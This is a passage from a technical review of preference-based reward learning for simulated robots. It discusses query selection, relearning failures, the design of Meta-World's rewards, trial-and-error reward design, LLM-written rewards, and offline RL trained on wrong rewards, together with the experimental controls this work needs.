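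### Accuracy where the policy is

If the quality of the reward matters, the next question is where it has to be good. Choosing to label the pairs on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees often does little better than choosing pairs at random, even though those labels should improve the reward model the most. Hu and colleagues think this is because such pairs often show behaviour the robot has already abandoned, a problem they call query-policy misalignment.

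They illustrate it with a point that must cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most 1 in each direction per step. The predefined reward is minus the distance to the goal. The teacher compares only eight pairs of five-step segments in the whole run, so each wasted comparison loses an eighth of the feedback. Choosing segments at random or by disagreement tended to select ones from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing from the latest attempts led to much faster learning. The resulting reward differed from the predefined one and penalised detours more strictly.

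Hu and colleagues give a short argument for why local accuracy should be enough. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions of the current policy, and α the critic's average error in estimating returns under the learned reward. The error in the estimated value of the policy is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α.

The bound doesn't include reward errors in states the policy never visits. At a discount factor of 0.99, though, errors in the states it does visit can be multiplied by 100. The argument assumes that a step from one of the policy's usual states leads to another, which suits a settled gait better than an arm that starts each attempt in a new place. It also applies only to judging the current policy. To improve, the actor must compare its usual actions with others, so the reward model has to be accurate slightly beyond what the robot already does.

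The proposed remedy, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes three things. It draws questions only from recent attempts, the last ten in most tasks. It also takes half of the steps used to train the critic from recent attempts, so the critic's estimates improve sooner in the states the current policy visits. Finally, it takes snippets of 35 to 45 steps from each labelled 50-step segment and gives them the same label. The next table shows final results with a scripted teacher, as returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the other three.

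| Task | Labels | SAC on predefined reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 670 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 100% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 91.6% | 58.4% | 65.0% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 100% | 79.6% | 84.4% |

QPA did better on every task, and on walker-walk it doubled the return. The manipulation results are much weaker evidence, because the gains are 5 to 7 percentage points and the standard deviations are mostly around 40. A single failed run could account for any of those gains.

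The choice of questions seems to explain much of the improvement in locomotion. Adding only QPA's way of choosing questions to PEBBLE improved performance considerably on the three tasks where Hu and colleagues tested it, and made the labelled segments much more probable under the current policy. When QPA drew 20% or 50% of its questions from the whole buffer, performance fell.

These results are some evidence against the view that steadiness matters most. QPA uses a single reward network, while PEBBLE averages three, and an average normally fluctuates less than a single network. Hu and colleagues didn't measure variation across refits, so QPA's reward may have been steady for other reasons. But on the quadruped tasks, QPA learned faster at first than SAC trained on the predefined reward, then stalled once the labels ran out and the reward stopped changing. Presumably the policy had moved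 into states that no label covered. When the teacher kept answering questions until the end, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on quadruped-run it reached a higher final score.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A learned reward that is accurate only around the current policy may be enough to train that policy but still describe the task poorly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tests for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring that policy by the predefined reward. The paper calls poor results relearning failures.

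The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose predefined reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

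More training gave better original policies but worse new ones. With 8 million steps, the original policy learned to run so early that nearly all the labelled segments showed fast running. With 1 million, they showed slow, medium and fast movement. The researchers suspect that the data from the longer run gives the reward model little information about how to get from stumbling to running. The original policy no longer needed that guidance because it could already run, but a new policy starts out stumbling and does need it.

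Reward models failed differently in another experiment, on a 20-by-20 grid with an inside room, where the robot earns reward, and an outside room, where it should not stay. The original policies usually stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outside, and a single reward network sometimes gave a very high reward to some square there. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks eliminated these failures because the networks gave falsely high rewards to different squares. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so its benefit would not have been visible from those policies alone.

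Training the original policy for longer did not always do damage. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the predefined one began to grow after 400,000 steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse because the growing differences didn't affect the best route.

These failures seem to conflict with Metcalf and colleagues' finding that frozen rewards often train good policies. The difference may come from the training data. REED trains its encoder on everything in the buffer, including poor early attempts, and it builds on PEBBLE, which begins with a period of free exploration. The HalfCheetah experiments had no such period. Nobody has tested whether either feature prevents relearning failures.

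The same results suggest that QPA's approach is risky when the rounds of questions are far apart, because the labels will skip the middle stages between clumsy and skilled, as they did on HalfCheetah. If the teacher answers questions often from the start, recent attempts will include every stage. Skipping stages may not matter for a robot that has to do one job in one setting, because the engineers can keep the policy and discard the reward. But it matters a great deal if they want to train a different robot on the reward later, or to claim that the reward captures the task.

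### The stability guess for RL-SaLLM-F

RL-SaLLM-F's high success rate comes from policies trained alongside its reward, so it doesn't show that the reward would train a new policy well. It also doesn't show that the reward was steady. Tu and colleagues' guess is about the reward model's training, but they observed the policy's success rate.

Training the reward network on imagined trajectories alone often left the robot unstable. One possible cause is that Tu and colleagues always label the imagined segment as better than the real one. This label is usually right when the real segment is a failure. Once the robot can press the button, however, the network has to score an imagined success above a real one, and it can do so only by lowering the reward for whatever distinguishes real movements from imagined ones. Labels on pairs of real segments would counteract this, because they still rank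 the robot's successes above its failures. Tu and colleagues didn't examine the cause, so this explanation is also a guess.

Imagined pairs may still steady the reward model when combined with labelled real ones. REED's results make this plausible, since extra training data that needed no teacher steadied the rewards when labels were few. The extra data also helped when some labels were wrong. On Button Press with 2,500 labels, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.37 to 0.21 when the teacher got 10% of the labels wrong, while contrastive REED's fell only from 0.49 to 0.42.

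Even so, RL-SaLLM-F's labels were much noisier than PEBBLE's, which should make its refits less steady. The imagined pairs would have had to more than offset that effect to give RL-SaLLM-F an advantage over PEBBLE. Tu and colleagues also write that double-checking stabilises performance by making the labels more accurate, in which case steadiness and accuracy can't be competing explanations.

### An experiment that would separate them

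To find out which matters more, experiments have to change steadiness and accuracy separately. Potential-based shaping can change steadiness without changing accuracy. An experimenter could take a finished reward, add shaping from a new random potential each time the algorithm would normally refit, and recompute the rewards in the buffer. The best policy and the reward's EPIC distance from the predefined reward would stay the same. But the correct value of each state would shift by minus its potential, so the critic would have to keep relearning these values. The experimenter could choose the size of the potentials to match the changes that PEBBLE's refits produce.

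Changing accuracy alone is easier, because the experimenter can freeze rewards fitted to different numbers of labels. Combining the two gives four conditions.

| | Less accurate reward | More accurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fitted to few labels | Fitted to many labels |
| Moving | Few labels, plus changing potentials | Many labels, plus changing potentials |

If policies trained on the less accurate frozen reward succeeded more often than those trained on the more accurate moving one, steadiness would have mattered more than accuracy, at least for changes of that size. The experimenter should measure accuracy on the new policies' attempts because, as the relearning failures show, a reward can look accurate on the old policy's data and fail elsewhere. The experiment would also need many more runs than usual. If each run either succeeds or fails completely and 80% succeed, the standard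 error of the success rate is 18 percentage points with five seeds and about 6 with fifty.

A smaller test of RL-SaLLM-F could freeze its final Button Press reward and PEBBLE's, then train new policies on each. Both rewards would be equally steady, so if RL-SaLLM-F's still produced more successful robots, its advantage would lie in the reward itself. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from training the reward and policy together, perhaps because RL-SaLLM-F's reward changed less with each refit or because it had better segments to label. The test requires only the saved reward networks and no further queries to the language model.

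## When the predefined reward is a weak measure of the goal

Tu and colleagues' other guess about RL-SaLLM-F was that the predefined reward measures the task poorly. If so, a learned reward that differs from it may be closer to the goal. How plausible this is depends on how people write such rewards, and Meta-World's designers have described in some detail how they wrote theirs.

### How Meta-World's designers wrote its rewards

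Meta-World's first set of rewards came from a single function. It guided the gripper to move above an object, descend to it, close its fingers, rise high enough to clear any wall, move across to the goal and descend again. The designers adapted the function to other tasks by removing steps. According to McLean and colleagues, this worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others optimizing the reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) notes that users' reports of problems led the developers to rewrite many of the rewards, which changed the results of standard algorithms.

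For the second set, the designers wanted no movement that was "obviously a result of the reward function and not the success criterion". They built each reward from conditions, such as the gripper being near the object. A curve turns each condition into a number between 0 and 1. The number is 1 when the condition holds and falls off slowly as the robot gets further from meeting it, so even a distant gripper earns a little more by moving closer. To require two conditions at once, the designers combined their values a and b with the Hamacher product,

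ab / (a + b − ab),

and they multiplied the final result by 10.

This kind of formula can rank two failures in an order that has little to do with the task. Suppose a reward for pressing a button combines how close the gripper is to the button (a) with how far its fingers have closed (b). An arm with both values at 0.5 earns 3.3 per step. An arm much nearer the button (a = 0.9) but with its fingers mostly open (b = 0.2) earns 2.0. A scripted teacher would prefer the arm that is further away, although neither has touched the button and both fail the success criterion.

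The designers also tuned the rewards to one learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). When PPO failed to learn a task, they added conditions to the reward until it succeeded. PPO ended up succeeding roughly 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps. A maximum reward of 10 per step worked significantly better than a maximum of 1, even though multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best.

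This kind of tuning does connect the reward to the goal. If PPO learns to succeed by maximizing the reward, high rewards and success must go together near the end of the task. But the tuning doesn't test whether the reward ranks failures sensibly, and ranking failures is much of what a scripted teacher does early in training.

### A lead that depended on the reward version

The change in rewards also distorted comparisons between algorithms. McLean and colleagues re-ran three methods for training one policy on ten tasks, using ten random seeds for each method. The table compares their success rates with those in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, one of the three methods.

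| Algorithm | Published (%) | Old rewards (%) | New rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

When both methods trained on the same rewards, Soft Modularization did slightly better than MOORE with the new rewards and 10 percentage points better with the old. The published column shows MOORE 17 points ahead, but its figure for Soft Modularization came from the old rewards, while the figures for MOORE and the third method came from the new ones.

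McLean and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the critic. All three methods build on SAC, and a critic predicts returns poorly when reward sizes differ greatly between tasks. In a simpler SAC-based method, the critic's error was far larger with the old rewards. RL², a meta-learning method, also did much worse with the old rewards, probably because its policy receives the raw reward as an input.

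### Rewards designed by trial and error

Adjusting a reward until the algorithm learns is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving cars and found that all eight teams who described their design process had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

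Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, where an agent has to find food and water. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and performance is again measured by the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' performance. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. Kendall's tau between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a reward function worked with one setting barely predicted how well it would work with another.

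Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for every pair of algorithms except PPO and A2C, for which it was 0.25. With one reward function, the agent stayed fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps when trained with DDQN, but for only 107 steps when trained with A2C.

Chance accounts for some of this disagreement, because each ranking used only ten runs per reward function and noise lowers a rank correlation. The DDQN example was the most extreme that Booth and colleagues found, so the gap was likely to shrink on repetition. It shrank in 30 further runs but did not disappear. The 90% interval for DDQN was about 95,000 to 183,000 steps, while the interval for A2C stayed below 60,000.

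The performance measure itself, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. A hand-written reward with hints about thirst did not help these two algorithms.

In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Almost all (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the performance measure alone.

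Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well as the best policy under the performance measure. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants had written a reward whose best policy did not do the task.

One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number is a reasonable grade for a state, but the algorithm adds the grades up. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step, while a trip to the food risks a long stretch of negative rewards, so the best policy is to drink forever. Most participants (83%) graded states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

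Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure is less well supported than the one for invalid rewards. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the participant had tried did better by at least 20,000 steps with any one of three standard algorithms. That margin is only 2% of the million steps in a training run, and the test ignored the algorithm the participant had chosen.

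The study covers one small grid, and a robot designer usually has more than an hour, but the task was also far simpler than anything a robot does. The failures in the harder layouts also fit the view in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a written reward is evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The paper proposes inferring the true objective from the reward and those situations, so that a robot can act cautiously in new ones.

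### When a language model writes the reward

If hand-written rewards are often poor, it should be possible to find better ones that look quite different. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for them with GPT-4. Given a description of the task and the simulator's code with the reward removed, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. The procedure trained a policy on each function that executed and scored the policy with a separate task measure, such as whether a cabinet was open or how far a robot had run. GPT-4 then received the best function with a summary of its training and wrote 16 variations. Five rounds and five restarts allowed up to 400 training runs per task.

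The resulting rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. If anything, the comparison favoured the human-written rewards, because Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that other researchers had tuned for those rewards.

Ma and colleagues plotted each Eureka reward's correlation with the human-written reward against its performance on the nine tasks. Most Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the human ones and trained better policies. A few correlated negatively and still did significantly better. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because human rewards are further from optimal on those tasks and leave more room for improvement.

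These results show that a reward can differ greatly from the predefined one and still train a better robot, but they don't show that such a difference indicates a good reward. The search kept rewards that earned a high task score, so it was unlikely to keep one that was both unusual and useless. Some of the weak correlations may also come from shaping that changes the reward without changing which policy is best.

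Eureka therefore searched for the optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense, checking against the goal at every round. RL-SaLLM-F never used the success rate to choose between reward networks, so if its reward was better than the predefined one, the improvement must have come from the language model's labels and imagined trajectories.

Ma and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the human-written reward as a starting point. On every task they tested, the resulting reward did at least as well as both the human reward and one found by searching from scratch, and generally better, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter, such as the distance from a finger to a handle, but are less skilled at combining them.

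### Labels on close pairs

Using a scripted teacher to turn the predefined reward into labels can add further problems. The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues shows some of these by varying how the teacher answers. Its teachers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each segment's sum of predefined rewards multiplied by a number β that sets how consistently the teacher chooses the larger sum. If two failed segments have sums of 3.1 and 3.0, a teacher with β = 1 would prefer the first 52% of the time. The usual scripted teacher has an infinite β, so it always prefers the first and gives the same label as when it prefers a success to a failure.

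The other variants change one thing each:

| Teacher | How it differs from the usual one |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Gives the wrong label 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both sums are low |

Random choices (β = 1) and mistakes led to worse policies, as expected. More surprisingly, on a hard task with a four-legged robot, the teachers that declared ties or declined to answer trained better policies than the teacher with perfect labels, even though every label they withheld would have been correct according to the predefined reward. A teacher that declines when both sums are low is in effect refusing to rank two failures.

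In another comparison on the same robot, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain produced more ties than other ways of choosing questions, but still led to better policies. Labeling two segments as about equally good can evidently help a reward network more than forcing a choice between them.

### People in place of the scripted teacher

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), from the REED researchers, compared the scripted teacher with people. The study trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The reward model received 100 labels in each of ten rounds. The last round came after 190,000 steps, and training continued to 500,000 steps.

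The comparison is cleanest in the first round, when the people and the script labelled the same clips because the robot had not yet learned anything about the tasks. The table shows returns under the predefined reward as a fraction of the returns from SAC trained directly on that reward, averaged over ten seeds.

| Labels and stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after the first round | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
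| Scripted, after the first round | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Human, after the last round | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Scripted, after the last round | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, labels from people who had never seen the predefined reward had increased it more than labels from the script that calculates it, even though the measure favours the script. When all the clips show random flailing, the sum of the predefined reward is apparently a poor basis for a label, even if the only aim is to raise that reward later. The human labels' advantage didn't last, and the two kinds of label performed about equally well on average over the first 190,000 steps.

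After the last round, the scripted labels did better on all three tasks, by a wide margin on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target, which is plausible because the clips look more and more alike. But the reward that produced the scripted labels is again used for scoring, so any crowd preference missing from that reward counts against the human labels.

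The walking task shows how hard the difference is to interpret. In Metcalf and colleagues' example, the crowd's labels taught the policy to run, with both feet off the ground at once, rather than walk. Yet policies trained on human labels averaged 80% of SAC's return on this task, which suggests that the predefined reward didn't penalize running much either.

Agreement with the script also predicted performance poorly. The two kinds of label could disagree fairly often and still train similarly good policies. Training only on pairs where the fifty people largely agreed with one another didn't meaningfully improve the policy.

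### Correcting the reward instead of replacing it

A predefined reward that is wrong in only a few places still reflects much of what its designer knew. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from 2025, keeps that reward and learns a correction to it from preferences. Eureka's results when it started from a human-written reward suggest why this might work better than learning a new reward from scratch.

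In the corridor with a bonus for moving between squares 2 and 3, for example, a correction has to change the rewards for only two of the seven moves. A teacher can expose the error by comparing two round trips from square 2, one through square 3 and one through square 1. Neither trip makes progress towards the goal, so a teacher who cares only about reaching it declares a tie. The flawed reward gives the first trip 0.4 and the second 0, which implies that the teacher will prefer the first 60% of the time. Training on the tie lowers the reward for moving between squares 2 and 3 towards its proper value.

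The labels must come from someone who judges the task itself. A scripted teacher that uses the flawed reward would prefer the trip through square 3, so a correction trained on its labels would not fix the flaw. Standard experiments with a scripted teacher take every label from the predefined reward, so they can never show a learned reward correcting it except by accident.

### The weak-reward guess for RL-SaLLM-F

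Taken literally, Tu and colleagues' guess is probably wrong for Button Press and Drawer Open, because SAC, trained on the predefined reward itself, did about as well on those tasks as RL-SaLLM-F. A weak reward would also be surprising, since Meta-World's designers tuned the second set of rewards until PPO could succeed with it. The guess is more likely to be right for the few tasks where PPO never reached a high success rate, and for the tasks that agents could not learn from the first set of rewards.

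The problem may be that the labels carry too little information. SAC receives the amount of reward at every step. If moving towards the button slightly lowers the reward now but leads to 10 per step once the button is down, its critic can learn that the move is worthwhile. A label covers only ten steps of an attempt that can last 500, and it records which sum of rewards is larger but not by how much.

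The loss function then gives small differences too much influence. Before the reward network has learned anything, it predicts 50% for every pair, so a label comparing sums of 3.1 and 3.0 influences the network as much as one comparing 100 and 3. Since most early pairs contain two failures, much of the training teaches the network to reproduce distinctions such as the one between open and closed fingers.

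B-Pref's results on the four-legged robot and the human advantage in the first round of labels both support this explanation. GPT-4o labeled more comparisons as ties than GPT-4o-mini and led to a better policy on Drawer Open, although switching to GPT-4o also improved other things. The re-run by Wang and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation, because the scripted teacher outperformed RL-SaLLM-F once it had longer segments and more labels.

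Weak scripted labels would explain why PEBBLE fell short of SAC, but not how RL-SaLLM-F did better than PEBBLE. The language model's labels on ten-step segments were no better than the scripted ones, since the robot failed to learn Button Press from them until Tu and colleagues added imagined trajectories. The scripted labels also can't be weak on every task, because PEBBLE used them and still learned faster than RL-SaLLM-F on some tasks.

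A small experiment could test the idea without a language model. PEBBLE could train on Button Press with the usual scripted teacher, with one that declares ties on close pairs, and with one that compares longer segments. If PEBBLE matched SAC with either change, the predefined reward would be adequate and the problem would be the usual way of turning it into labels.

### Telling an error from a correction

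When the learned reward and the predefined reward rank two attempts in opposite orders, and only one attempt succeeded, the success criterion shows which ranking is correct. The learned reward has corrected the predefined one if it ranks the successful attempt higher, and is wrong otherwise.

If both attempts failed, the success criterion can't distinguish between them. A finer measure may help, such as how many of the instruction's conditions the robot met. Otherwise, how the rewards rank the attempts matters only through its effect on learning, which can be judged by training policies on each reward and comparing how often they succeed. Many disagreements over failed attempts may be neither errors nor corrections, because both attempts can be equally useless.

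Neither reward can show whether a difference between them is a correction or an error. Scoring policies with the predefined reward makes every correction look like an error, which is why the late advantage of scripted labels over human ones is hard to interpret. Scoring them with the learned reward hides that reward's own errors. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for example, the robot scored higher on the learned reward than the policy it was compared with but succeeded far less often.

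A task score can also need correcting. Eureka scored a running humanoid by the distance it covered. After a person described how the gait should change and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly, the robot ran a little slower. But a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both versions preferred the revised one. For goals like this, people have to provide the independent measure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a reward's ranking of sets of trajectories with a person's ranking, and warns that the result may be unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

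## Training on recorded data, where a wrong reward may hardly matter

A policy's success rate is evidence of the quality of its learned reward only if a different reward would have produced a different policy. When a robot learns entirely from recordings of earlier attempts, the reward sometimes makes surprisingly little difference.

### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The robot collects no new data during training. To use a learned reward, researchers collect preference labels on recorded segments, train a reward network on those labels, and use it to score every step in the dataset.

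Offline training has difficulty with actions that the recordings don't contain. The critic learns partly from its own estimate of the value of the policy's next action. If that action was never recorded, the estimate is a guess, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic overestimates. A robot learning online would try the action, receive a low reward and correct the estimate, but an offline learner gets no such correction.

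Offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic. Some lower the estimated value of actions that are rare or missing in the data, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with one of three wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the original reward. They trained about 16,000 policies using five offline algorithms.

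The table shows ATAC's scores under the predefined reward, averaged over ten seeds. ATAC is one of the more pessimistic algorithms. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "replay" recordings from the many policies that came before it, and "medium-expert" recordings from a half-trained policy and an expert. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without a reward.

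| Dataset | Imitation | Predefined | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Its predefined reward is higher for staying upright and for speed, so the negated reward penalises both. The policy trained on the negated reward still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recordings.

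For Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall before training on the wrong rewards. The "predefined" column uses data with the same deletions, which greatly affect some algorithms. CQL, a popular offline method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker data with the predefined reward before the deletions. After them, it scored 2.1 with the predefined reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, so nearly all of the drop came from the deletions.

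Li and colleagues also recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 Meta-World tasks, using a hand-written controller and adding noise to its movements in 100 of the attempts. On Button Press, CQL succeeded in 88% of new attempts with the predefined reward, 83% with zero rewards, 84% with random ones and 94% with negated ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and plain imitation succeeded in 98%. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the predefined reward and at least 83% with each wrong reward, while imitation succeeded in 58%.

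### How the recordings replace the reward

The Hopper recordings have the falls deleted, so they contain nothing about what happens after the robot loses its balance. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a very low value, say −100, to states it has no data on.

If the negated reward is −0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever gives a total discounted reward of −0.5 / 0.01 = −50. Falling after 50 steps gives about −20 from those steps and about −60 from the discounted −100, for a total of about −80. The robot does better by staying up, even though the reward penalises every upright step.

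The pessimism about unknown states has to be strong enough. If they were valued at −40, falling would be worth −44 and the robot would fall. Deleting the falls from the data also matters, because if a fall appeared there as an ordinary ending with nothing after it, falling would be worth −20 and the robot would again fall.

Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward, right or wrong, without leaving the states and actions in the data. Imitation lacks this incentive and copies recorded actions even when they lead to a fall 50 steps later, which is why it scored much lower than ATAC on Hopper.

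Staying within the data helps only if the policies that can do so are good, a condition Li and colleagues call positive data bias. It holds on the medium Hopper data because the robot scores more the longer it stays upright. It also holds when an expert made all the recordings, since the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert.

Li and colleagues had to create the bias in Meta-World, where every attempt normally lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds. They acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias. They changed the environment to end an attempt when it succeeds and marked that ending as final, so the algorithm counts no possible losses after it. Failed attempts stop at 500 steps without this mark, so what comes next is unknown and the algorithm estimates it pessimistically. This makes finishing the task the safe choice under any reward.

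The wrong rewards contained no useful information about the task, but the way the recordings ended did. The researchers also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, picking the setting that scored best under the predefined reward or succeeded most often. An engineer with only a wrong reward could not have tuned it this way.

### Where a wrong reward still ruins the policy

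HalfCheetah attempts never end early, so every recording has the same length and survival doesn't distinguish good running from bad. On the medium data, training with wrong rewards did about as well as imitation. On the medium-expert data it did much worse, because the robot could stay within the data by running well or badly, and the wrong reward affected which it learned. The Hopper replay data also contain many ways of staying upright, and wrong rewards lowered scores there by 22 to 51 points.

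More varied data can therefore make a policy more dependent on its reward. Li and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's bias by training on all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

bias = best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100, the ATAC results give a bias of 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The bias is infinite when the worst score equals the best possible one, because good and bad rewards then lead to the same score on that dataset.

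### Benchmarks that need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had come across the same problem while looking for ways to test learned rewards. They replaced every reward in 17 datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained four offline algorithms. For their main algorithm, AWR (advantage-weighted regression), they measured the damage as

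(true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial),

where "true" is the score with the predefined reward and the trivial scores come from the zero reward, the average reward and a random policy. They counted a dataset as suitable for testing learned rewards if the damage was at least 20%, and only five of the 17 qualified.

Two of the five are mazes in which the recordings show a ball moving between random places, and the damage there was over 85%. The others are weaker choices. On a kitchen task, the predefined and zero rewards both gave scores that round to 0.3. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, the predefined reward gave a score of 11 and the zero reward gave −48, while policies trained on better data scored around 4,000.

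AWR's insensitivity is easy to explain. It copies each recorded action with a weight of

exp( (R − V(s)) / β ),

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the estimated return from that state, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes plain imitation. A constant reward other than zero can still carry information when attempts differ in length, because a positive constant favours longer attempts and a negative one favours shorter attempts.

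The algorithm also affects whether a benchmark needs a reward. On HalfCheetah's replay data, replacing the predefined reward with the average reward reduced AWR's score from 4,138 to 3,935, but CQL's fell from 5,603 to 1,145.

Shin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that the recordings do not already demonstrate. In one, a ball had to reach a goal in a maze while avoiding a forbidden region. In others, it had to circle an open space in either direction or trace shapes such as a Z, although the recordings showed only trips between random points. They also recorded 1,000 random attempts with CartPole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, and used them to teach three behaviours. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, on which the robot performed each behaviour.

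| Behaviour | Recordings | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The two spinning policies learned from identical data but moved in opposite directions, so the difference must have come from the learned rewards.

### Constant and shuffled rewards as controls

Shin and colleagues' results on older benchmarks show how easy it is to mistake a good policy for evidence of a good reward. The next table gives AWR's scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and AWR with the predefined reward scores 100. The learned reward came from preference labels on pairs that an ensemble disagreed about, and each score averages three seeds.

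| Dataset | Learned | Average reward | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 94 | 104 | 83 |
| Medium-sized maze | 86 | −16 | −11 |

On Hopper, policies trained on the learned reward achieved 94% of the score, but policies trained on a constant reward did even better, so the result is no evidence that the network learned anything about hopping. The 86% in the maze is good evidence that the network learned something about the task, because policies trained on constant rewards did worse there than a random policy.

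A good policy is evidence that the learned reward is accurate only if an uninformative reward produces a worse policy with the same data, algorithm and tuning. One such control is a constant reward, which reflects only the length of each attempt. When lengths vary, both positive and negative constants are worth testing. Another control shuffles the learned rewards among the recorded steps, which keeps their range and average but breaks their connection to what the robot did. If the learned reward does no better than these controls, it may still be accurate, but training on that dataset can't show that it is.

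Some later work includes such checks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests its datasets with zero, random and negated rewards, and considers a dataset inappropriate for preference learning if these rewards produce good policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for the predefined reward and for zero rewards alongside those for learned rewards. On most tasks, the predefined reward gives an upper bound on the learned rewards' scores and zero rewards give a lower bound.

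### Robots that explore freely

Online algorithms such as SAC lack the pessimism that would keep a robot near good behaviour, and an untrained robot does not yet behave well in any case. In the usual version of Meta-World, attempts have a fixed length, so a constant reward gives every policy the same return and the robot does not learn to approach the button. A negated reward would teach it to move away. Exploration also takes the robot to states where nobody has checked the reward, which can lead to relearning failures and reward misidentification.

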